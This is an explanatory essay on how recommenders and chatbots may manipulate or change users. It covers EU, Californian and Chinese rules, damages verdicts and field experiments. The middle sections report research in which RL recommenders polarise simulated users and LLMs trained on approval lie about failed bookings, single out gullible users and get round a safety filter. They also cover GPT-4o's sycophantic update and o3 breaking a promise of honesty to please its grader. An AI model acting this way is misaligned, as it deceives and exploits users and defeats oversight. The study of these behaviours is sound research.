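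Accounts of the EU KIDS Act's rule on recommenders differ. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, describes a duty to drop implicit engagement signals for minors, while Martin describes a ban on relying *solely* on engagement. A formula with 99 per cent of its weight on minutes watched and 1 per cent on a survey would satisfy the second rule but not the first. A committee of the European Parliament has asked for a stricter rule, a ban on engagement-based recommenders for minors, according to SCL's *European Parliament committee calls for new EU measures*.

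The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would let adult consumers turn off addictive features, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), Fernandes and Palumbo note that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

### Manipulation under the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, appears to directly ban the harm Russell describes. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision. The person must also take a decision that she would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm to someone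 or be reasonably likely to. Fines go up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A video company's recommender can manipulate Ruth even if nobody at the company wants it to. Whether it then breaks Article 5 depends largely on the word "purposefully". The Act's recitals state that the provider need not intend the harm, and the wording on distortion covers effects as well as objectives. Both weigh against reading "purposefully" to require that a person chose the technique, which would make an engagement optimiser lawful if it found the technique by itself. The Commission goes further in its guidelines of February 2025, recognising that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its data, or because such techniques can game reinforcement learning from human feedback. On that reading, the purpose lies in how the system behaves, which is close to the test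 of intent that Carroll and colleagues discuss.

The other conditions are harder to meet. If Ruth stays up for one more clip, a court must decide whether autoplay impaired her ability to make an informed decision or just made it easy to keep watching. If a year of recommendations has given her a taste for gossip, she may now choose it fully informed and thinking clearly. Article 5 protects decisions, and a slow change in preference can happen without impairing any of them. The harm must also be significant, though the recitals allow it to accumulate over time.

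A second prohibition in Article 5 covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It keeps the tests of distortion and significant harm but doesn't require a purposefully manipulative technique, so a feed that keeps 12-year-olds awake is more likely to fall under it than Ruth's.

### California's addictive feeds and China's addictive algorithms

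California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, regulates "addictive feeds" without addressing whether they manipulate users. It defines such a feed by how it is built, as a personalised stream based on a user's past behaviour, and bars platforms from showing one to minors without verifiable parental consent. Platforms must also turn personalisation off by default and cap a minor's default feed at one hour a day. The cap is the closest equivalent in any of these laws to Weitzman's limit. By 2027 companies must assess whether each user is a minor.

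Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block these provisions, arguing that they violate free speech. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila denied a preliminary injunction because the companies were unlikely to win. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains his reasoning. A company that bans videos about self-harm makes a value judgement, which the US Constitution protects, but it expresses no view about cats when it recommends cat videos because a model predicts that the user will watch them. Davila wrote that such a feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". The ruling did not finally decide the case.

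Comparing a feed to a mirror fits poorly with a law about addiction, because a legislature would have little reason to restrict a feed that only reflected children's interests. Russell's complaint is that feeds change the interests they are supposed to serve. An algorithm can change a person without expressing anything, so the comparison and the complaint are compatible. But a state that defends its law by arguing that ranking is only prediction may find it harder to argue in another case that ranking influences people.

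Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022 ban outright the use of models that induce users to become addicted or to spend too much. They also require companies to let users switch personalised recommendations off. Most fines under these rules run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000), which is trivial for a large platform, so enforcement depends on the authorities' other powers. Draft rules of December 2025 on humanlike chatbots addressed the objective itself, telling providers not to make addiction or control of users' psychology a design goal.

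Despite this, Kuaishou trained its recommender with RL in a way that increased the time users spent in the app. A rule against inducing addiction requires someone to decide when extra time in the app counts as addiction.

### Damages as a price set afterwards

In the United States, juries have begun to put a price on this kind of harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their services and in failing to warn users. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70 per cent of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The court told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for what other people had posted, so the case focused on features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Meta and Google,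 which owns YouTube, said they would appeal.

A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for breaking the state's consumer protection law. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too. The sum is much larger, but the case was mostly about child exploitation and misleading safety claims, so it is weaker evidence of what addictive design costs.

A company that expects such verdicts faces something like a tax. Suppose one user in 10,000 suffers $3 million of harm. The average harm is $300 per user, and the company would expect to pay that much if every victim sued and won. It would then have a reason to look for the cheapest remedy, as the factory owner did, without a regulator having to choose one. But if only one victim in a hundred sues and wins, the expected payment falls to $3 per user, and each award would have to be a hundred times the harm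 to bring it back to $300. The Los Angeles jury's punitive damages doubled the award, which is the right multiple only if half of all victims sue and win.

A tax authority needs to know the average harm, across millions of people, from one more hour or one more notification. A jury considering one person's case can see her medical records, hear how she lived before and after she started using the app, watch lawyers cross-examine the experts, and read what the company's staff wrote about the risk. It can also distinguish someone whom the app harmed from someone who watched for just as long without being harmed, while a tax on viewing time is the same for both.

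A jury also learns less than a tax authority would want. Its award is one total for years of using several features together, so an engineer cannot tell from it how much to lower the weight on watch time. The jury hears only from people who sue, often long after the design has changed. People sue only if they believe they have been harmed, so if a feed changes someone's tastes and she likes the new ones, she will not sue.

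### What each rule restricts

| Rule | Main target | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Outcome | The company must assess risks and reduce them |
| Changes sought from Meta | Mostly features | No autoplay or infinite scroll by default; less weight on engagement |
| Changes sought from TikTok in November | Objective | No use of viewing time; more use of stated preferences |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Outcome, with a test of technique | Bans distortion that causes significant harm |
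| SB 976 | Features | No personalised feed for minors without consent; one hour a day by default |
| KIDS Act (proposed) | Features and objective | Restricts listed features and engagement signals for minors |
| Chinese rules of 2022 | Outcome | Ban models that induce addiction |
| Damages for negligence | Outcome, with a test of care | The company pays for harm it should have prevented |

None of them restricts reinforcement learning as such or limits how far ahead a system's rewards may reach. If TikTok stopped using viewing time but trained a policy to maximise likes over the next year, it would meet the Commission's request about viewing time, but the policy would still have the incentive in the click example if users with narrow tastes give more likes. SB 976 probably comes closest to removing that incentive, though only by accident. Without a record of what a child has watched, an RL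 recommender cannot learn which videos would change that child, although it could still learn what keeps children in general watching.

### Whether the measures work

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research body, published its review *Addictive online design* (2026) on 11 November 2026, the day the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. The review traces addictive features to the business model that rewards them. It also covers what researchers know about how well different policy measures work, what they don't yet know, and where they disagree.

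The Commission's own cases suggest that the mildest measures are weak. Its investigators concluded that reminders are too easy to dismiss at both Meta and TikTok, and that parental controls require too much of parents. The finding on parents is also relevant to SB 976, which lets a parent restore the personalised feed. Isola adds that TikTok measures its user tools by how many people adopt them, which does not show their effect. Removing personalisation does more to cut viewing. In tests on Facebook and Instagram, chronological feeds reduced viewing but also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources.

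China tried a hard time limit on a large scale in 2019, when it restricted minors to 90 minutes of video games on most days. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, David Zendle and colleagues examined more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. Their data covered players of all ages, so they could have missed a fall confined to minors.

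## Do trained systems learn to change people? Simulations and language models

Russell's argument starts from the claim that a learner can gain by shifting people's preferences. The click example showed that this gain is possible, but left open whether a system would learn to pursue it through ordinary training. The system might never show the items that change people during training, or the extra clicks might come too late for training to reinforce showing those items.

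In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed, hidden and pursued. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it ends up behaving that way. The usual way to hide an incentive is to make the learner myopic, as with a discount factor of 0 in the click example.

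### How a myopic learner can come to act for the future

Krueger and colleagues introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its users like or which people use it. For example, inflammatory news can attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away. The shift is not always harmful. A collision alarm that works well prevents the crashes it predicts.

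Krueger and colleagues built a game based on the prisoner's dilemma to test which learners respond to a hidden incentive. In the game, a learner plays against its own past self, so its reward depends on its current action and its action in the previous round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did last time, cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises its reward in the next round by 1. Cooperating therefore resembles showing a shifting item, and it increases the learner's total discounted reward if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the learner should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

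They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several learners side by side and, at intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 a round and one that always defects earns −0.5, so the copying favours cooperators even though no learner looks ahead. Large populations often ended up cooperating, and did so more often when the copying was more frequent. In a similar test, a supervised learner had to predict two random numbers. With the outer loop, it learned to make a needlessly bad prediction of one number, because that made the other easier to predict next time.

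Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings, failed even without an outer loop. With γ at 0 and one action in ten chosen at random, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. Such a learner mostly repeats its last action, so its estimate for defecting comes mainly from rounds that followed a defection (reward −0.5), and its estimate for cooperating comes mainly from rounds that followed cooperation (reward 0). Comparing the two estimates can hide the immediate advantage of defecting.

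These results weaken the case for capping how far ahead a system's rewards may reach, which looked like a better rule than a ban on RL. Engineers who keep whichever version earns most are running an outer loop. Suppose a company tests two versions of the recommender in the click example, each on its own group of broad users. One version serves present tastes and earns 0.5 clicks per item. The other shows shifting items until a user becomes narrow. The shifting version averages slightly less than 0.5 over the first six items, and more than 0.5 over seven or more. A company that runs a long enough test will adopt it, even if both versions have a discount factor of 0. Longer tests measure clickbait's effect on a service more accurately, but they are also more likely to select a version because it changed its users.

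Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which repeatedly moves learners between copies of the environment so that a learner that gives up reward now does not receive the later benefit itself. If the two versions of the recommender swapped users at random after every item, both would meet the same mix of broad and narrow users. The two versions do equally well with narrow users, and the one that serves present tastes does better with broad users, so it would come out ahead as long as any broad users remained. In the game, swapping cut cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

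Swapping did not work well in a simulated news service. Users of each type have their own interests and their own loyalty to the service. Seeing an article at the top of the page always makes them more interested in its topic, and their loyalty rises or falls with how much the article interests them. The recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts their clicks, so predictable users raise its score, as Russell suspected. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training did, and users' interests changed faster and further. The extra drift appeared only once learners were more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training, so an early version passing a test for such drift may be weak evidence about a more capable successor.

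Krueger and colleagues found that changing only the training method increased the drift, with the same kind of users and the same measure of success. Some drift was expected because, as they emphasise, these users change "by construction".

### A recommender that polarises its users

The news simulation used a small supervised network. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied an RL recommender closer to those in the research literature. They use *user tampering* to mean changing a user's opinions in order to get more engagement later. Under their definition, a recommender is exploiting user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy in an imaginary world where recommendations have no effect on what users want. This resembles the test for intent that Carroll and colleagues discuss.

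In their simulation, the recommender shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. It records what it has shown and what the user clicked, but has no direct information about her opinions. One of the five users, the "strong left" user, starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking any other. Each article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click her own side's articles afterwards, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

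The recommender, trained by Q-learning, learned a three-phase strategy. With a left-wing user, it showed mainly left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed her political leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which she seldom clicked. For the rest of the session it showed left-wing articles, which she now liked more. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrist articles to the centrist user, who could not be polarised. It used the same strategy with users it had not been trained on.

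The result depends heavily on how the simulated users are assumed to behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each right-wing article multiplies the strong left user's chance of clicking a left-wing one by 1.1. Showing her only left-wing articles earns 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing articles first earns 0.7 clicks from those and then 23 × 0.75 from the rest, about 18 in all. If the multiplier is 1.02 instead, showing even one right-wing article lowers the total. The simulated users also never get bored, close the app or change their minds for any other reason.

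Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarising effect on field research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, but they describe their version as greatly simplified. They also chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, while the neural-network version used in industry may not. Their result therefore mainly shows that polarising these simulated users is the best policy. It gives much less evidence about whether a commercial system would discover that policy.

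The advantage was also small. A crude alternative, which recommended articles at random ten times and then stayed with whichever source had earned the most clicks per article, collected about as much reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the polarising policy even though a mostly harmless one would have done nearly as well. The small difference also suggests that a company could forbid such a policy without losing much reward, at least with users like these.

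Micah Carroll, Russell and co-authors had already studied RL recommenders that shift simulated users' preferences, and had added a penalty for such shifts. In each of these simulations, the researchers specified how people change, and the systems learned to exploit those changes for higher reward.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

A language model can choose from far more actions than a recommender with three news sources, since it can flatter, argue, lie or leave something out. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what such a model learns when the reward is users' approval.

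They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, which were language models instructed to rate its replies. The best-rated and worst-rated conversations became training examples. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made replies like the well-rated ones more probable and those like the badly rated ones less so. This method suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it doesn't require comparing two replies to the same message. The conversations began from 128,000 different situations in four settings.

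| Setting | What led to approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket | Silence about a failed booking | To say that it had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A user who tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

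The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the Llama model.

Williams and colleagues set up the ratings so that harmful replies would often win approval, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. But almost none of the model's initial replies were problematic, and it could explore only through random variation in its replies. The researchers had thought its safety training might keep it from ever producing harmful ones.

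### Singling out the two per cent

Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. So Williams and colleagues made most of the simulated users in the therapy setting sensible and only a few "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The background text for gameable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the text didn't mention gullibility and the groups differed in some other way.

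A made-up example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose gameable users approve of encouragement 90 per cent of the time and of sound advice 30 per cent of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10 per cent of the time and of sound advice 70 per cent of the time.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 11.6% |
| Advise everyone soundly | 69.2% |
| Encourage only gameable users | 70.4% |

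A model that had to treat everyone alike would give sound advice, but one that can tell the groups apart raises average approval by 1.2 percentage points by treating them differently. A company monitoring that average would notice a slight improvement at most.

This targeting is possible because models can adapt to each user, an ability that companies sell as personalisation. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are better protected from it than users, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Wen and colleagues, whom they cite, found that training on human approval can lead models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding answers.

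### Safeguards that failed or backfired

As a first safeguard, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as three-quarters of the total. But it improved the model's scores on public safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about failed bookings. The model instead learned to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned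 harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often showed no change after training, even when every simulated user was gameable. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the scores matched those of the original model. A general test is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. The company that trained the model could look for it in conversations like those used in training, but an outside auditor would need access to those conversations.

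Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues gave the model a private scratchpad, it nearly always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. They hesitate to treat this reasoning as evidence of intent, because it may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

How much the model changes the user depends on the setting. A lie about a booking changes what the user believes, and one-sided advice changes what she decides to do. In the therapy and political settings, the model endorses something the user already wants or thinks. None of the four settings required the model to give a user a new taste and benefit from it later. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and no simulated user returned later with changed preferences. Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding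 the model over up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. Their experiments are therefore strong evidence that training on approval can teach a model to exploit people as they are, but weaker evidence that it teaches a model to change them.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

Five months later, OpenAI did something similar with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

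OpenAI trains its chat models by RL on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes prefer a more agreeable reply.

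This can happen without any change to the main signal. In an invented example, a frank reply gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 from users, and a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply scores higher, by 0.8 to 0.6, when the main signal has all the weight, but the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, when users' ratings have 40 per cent of it.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released it, a decision it later called wrong.

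OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

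The episode is good evidence about flattery because it involved a commercial product and real people's ratings, and the failure matched what Williams and colleagues had found with simulated users, including the reassuring test scores. But OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal. OpenAI calls its account of the cause an "early assessment".

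The episode is much weaker evidence about preference change. The model learned to please people who already liked agreement, and OpenAI's accounts include no measurement of whether anyone's wants or opinions changed. If users had come to enjoy flattery, the company's user tests would have counted that as a success. The full release lasted only a few days. There is also no sign that the model treated susceptible users differently, as the model trained on simulated users did.

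In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help against flattery that people soon tire of, but, like any long-term objective, it increases the gain from changing what satisfies people.

### Models that pursue the grader's approval

The recommenders in the simulations found an action that increased their reward by chance and repeated it, without any concept of a reward or a user. Recent language models can reason about how somebody will score their work, and researchers have begun to measure whether RL teaches them to do so.

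*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this *reward-seeking* from reward hacking. One example of reward hacking is a video-game boat that spins in circles to collect points but has no concept of reward. A reward-seeker works out what will score well and acts on that, and may therefore do what its designers wanted. In these terms, the polarising recommender is a reward hacker but not a reward-seeker.

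Good behaviour looks the same in a model that is trying to do the task and in one that is trying to get a high score. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed. They trained two copies of it on different invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other set these preferences were swapped. They rated the model as more reward-seeking the more the copies' behaviour differed in the direction of what the grader supposedly rewarded. They used training rather than a prompt to convey the grader's preferences because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

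They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
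| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions also tended more to follow the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers, for example on quotation marks. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

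The o3 result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its RL training, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a single model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it shows that RL need not produce reward-seeking.

Such differences may come from how varied the training is. The habit of working out what the grader will reward can help in every kind of task, whereas a narrower trick earns reward in only one. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the training tasks makes reward-seeking dominant by the end, even when it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition,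 a more general method that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to test arguments that have so far been mostly verbal.

Højmark's experiments used automated graders and tasks that were mainly about code, so they did not involve anyone's preferences. The results are still relevant to assistants that learn from human approval, where the grader is a person. A reward-seeking assistant would try to work out what its particular user will approve of. That alone leads to flattery, as in the GPT-4o episode, but not to changing the user.

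A language model, however, may not need trial and error to learn how to change people. The polarising recommender could learn that way because its users changed within 30 articles and it could repeat its trials as often as needed. Real tastes probably shift over months, which makes the link between an action and its reward hard to find in the data. A model that has already learned from its training text how habits form, and that reasons about what will earn approval, could try to change someone without ever having been rewarded for it.

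## How far do feeds and chatbots change real people? The sceptics and the field experiments

Real people may be much harder to influence than simulated users. Several teams have run randomised experiments on feeds, including one experiment with 8 million users, and some of the social scientists who ran them doubt that recommenders change anyone's politics much.

### The case for doubt

A sceptic can accept Russell's argument that a capable enough system would get more clicks by making people more predictable, and still doubt that it describes any feed running today. Changing people is hard, and a present-day recommender can get clicks more easily by showing people what they already like. Any gain from changing them would be small by comparison, and noise in the data might hide it.

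Some rough numbers give an idea of the difference. To have a good chance of telling two versions of a feed apart, a company needs about

n = 16p(1 − p) / δ²

views of each, where p is the click rate and δ is the difference between the versions. Suppose p is 50 per cent. A better match to Ruth's present tastes that adds 5 percentage points shows up after 1,600 views. A shift in her tastes that adds a tenth of a point some months later takes 4 million. The largest platforms do have that much data, so noise alone does not settle the matter for them, but a click that comes months after the video lies beyond the published time horizons.

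Learning about something is also different from coming to want it. If the service introduces Ruth to a sourdough channel and she watches forty of its videos, her clicks become easier to predict, which benefits the recommender, but she may have wanted such a channel all along.

Fears about new media have a poor record, too. In 1941 Mary Preston reported in the *Journal of Pediatrics* that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to film horrors and radio crime dramas. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a US Senate subcommittee that comic books contributed to juvenile delinquency. The historian Carol Tilley later read his case notes and found that he had altered children's statements and merged several children into one. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed 600 Ohio voters through the 1940 presidential campaign and found that propaganda mostly reinforced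 what people already thought. This record is a reason to ask for measurements of what feeds do, though it doesn't show that fears about them are wrong.

### Who watches extreme videos

Much of the evidence on YouTube, the usual example of a feed that radicalises people, favours the sceptics. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues followed 1,181 American adults in the second half of 2020. For a median of 133 days, a browser extension recorded what each person watched and what YouTube recommended.

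Only 6 per cent of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and nine people accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on such videos. Subscribers to the channel accounted for 81 per cent of the views, and about half of the views followed a visit to a page outside YouTube. Viewers tended to have held hostile attitudes beforehand. In a statistical model, people with the lowest scores on a 2018 survey of hostility to women watched extremist channels for about five seconds a week, compared with 51 minutes for those with the highest scores.

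Chen and colleagues also counted "rabbit holes", which they defined as cases where someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to that channel. They found 108, or about one in every 4,500 video visits.

Tests with automated accounts gave similar results. *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* scored videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right) as automated accounts followed trails of recommendations. The average moved from −0.75 to −0.79 on the far left and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the far right. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes Manoel Ribeiro, who co-wrote another study of the recommender, as saying that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than users typically do.

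*Exploring YouTube’s Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* summarises Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips's criticism of what they call the "Zombie Bite" model, in which a video infects a passive viewer. They think YouTube supplies radical material to people whose views already fit it.

Not all the research agrees. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* found that six out of seven studies implicated the recommender in pathways to extremist content. But the review counts rather weak links. One of the six studies showed that users could get from an anti-extremist video to an extremist one in two clicks, but not whether they did so or how it affected them.

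The timing of the data is a more serious problem for the sceptics. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to show less borderline material, and the company says that non-subscribers then spent 70 per cent less time watching such material through recommendations. Someone who subscribed to an extremist channel in 2020 may have found it years earlier through the old recommender, and may already have been watching when she answered the 2018 survey. So the study describes the 2020 audience well but can't explain how it formed. Brendan Nyhan, who co-wrote the study, cautioned in a Dartmouth article that the findings do not exonerate YouTube, which still hosts the videos for free and sends them to subscribers.

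### Taking personalisation away

Experiments deal with self-selection by assigning people to feeds at random. For the largest, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian video platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. For a month the platform showed 2 million randomly chosen users a random selection of posts, while 6 million others kept their personalised feeds. Kalra focused on "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that a classifier scored as abusive, most of which attack India's Muslim minority.

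Views of toxic posts fell by 27 per cent. The heaviest viewers of such posts saw 49 per cent fewer. The lightest viewers saw about 13 in the month instead of 10, so personalisation had been reducing their exposure. Total time on the platform fell by 35 per cent, and the most affected users reported spending more time on other apps.

People's sharing preferences changed much less. They shared 20 per cent fewer toxic posts, a smaller drop than in views, because they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the groups, though it could have detected a gap of 5 percentage points. Kalra concludes that users' behaviour is largely unresponsive and estimates that a 1 per cent cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing by only 0.16 per cent. That estimate comes from a model that assumes users' tastes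 are fixed, so it cannot be evidence that they are fixed. Users had also used the personalised feed before the experiment, and a month without it would not necessarily undo any effects it had had.

The experiments that Meta and outside academics ran during the 2020 US election have the same limitation. Each lasted about three months and included more than 20,000 consenting users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that switching people to chronological feeds showed them more political content. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Another experiment removed reshared posts. None of these changes affected political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

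These are good experiments with large samples, and they are evidence against the view that Facebook's ranking was polarising its users month by month in 2020. They may have missed an effect because the comparison group had an unusual feed. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures around the election, which temporarily reduced untrustworthy news in the standard feed. People may also hold their opinions more firmly than usual during a presidential campaign, though Kalra found no change in attitudes during a calmer period in India.

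### Making the recommendations worse or better

Researchers can also build an algorithm that should do more harm, instead of removing one. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, made a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 Americans. In the first three, each person watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. The "slanted" version offered three videos on the same side as the last one and one on the other side, while the "balanced" version offered two of each.

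Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often in the slanted version than in the balanced one, and conservatives chose conservative videos 12 points more often. Their opinions on the policy hardly moved. Most effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 in a conservative direction on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole directly by assigning people sequences of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at one level, and Liu and colleagues report no substantial polarisation overall.

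A difference of 6 to 12 percentage points over four choices amounts to between a quarter and a half of one video, so one would expect a small effect on opinion. Choosing the *first* video for people with moderate views did change their opinions, by two or three times the smallest effect that the experiments could reliably detect. The videos could therefore persuade people, but the slanted recommendations changed what people watched too little for this to matter within a session averaging 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from longer exposure or on small, susceptible groups.

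*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on the real feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. *Affective polarisation* is dislike of the other party and its supporters, as distinct from disagreement about policy. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with four or more. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. Participants used X as usual for three days. For the next week, a browser extension moved the flagged posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. One of the researchers told Northeastern University that the extension removed nothing.

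Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points cooler. The anger and sadness participants reported while scrolling changed by 4 to 5 points out of 100, but neither differed significantly in the survey after the experiment. Most participants noticed nothing, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

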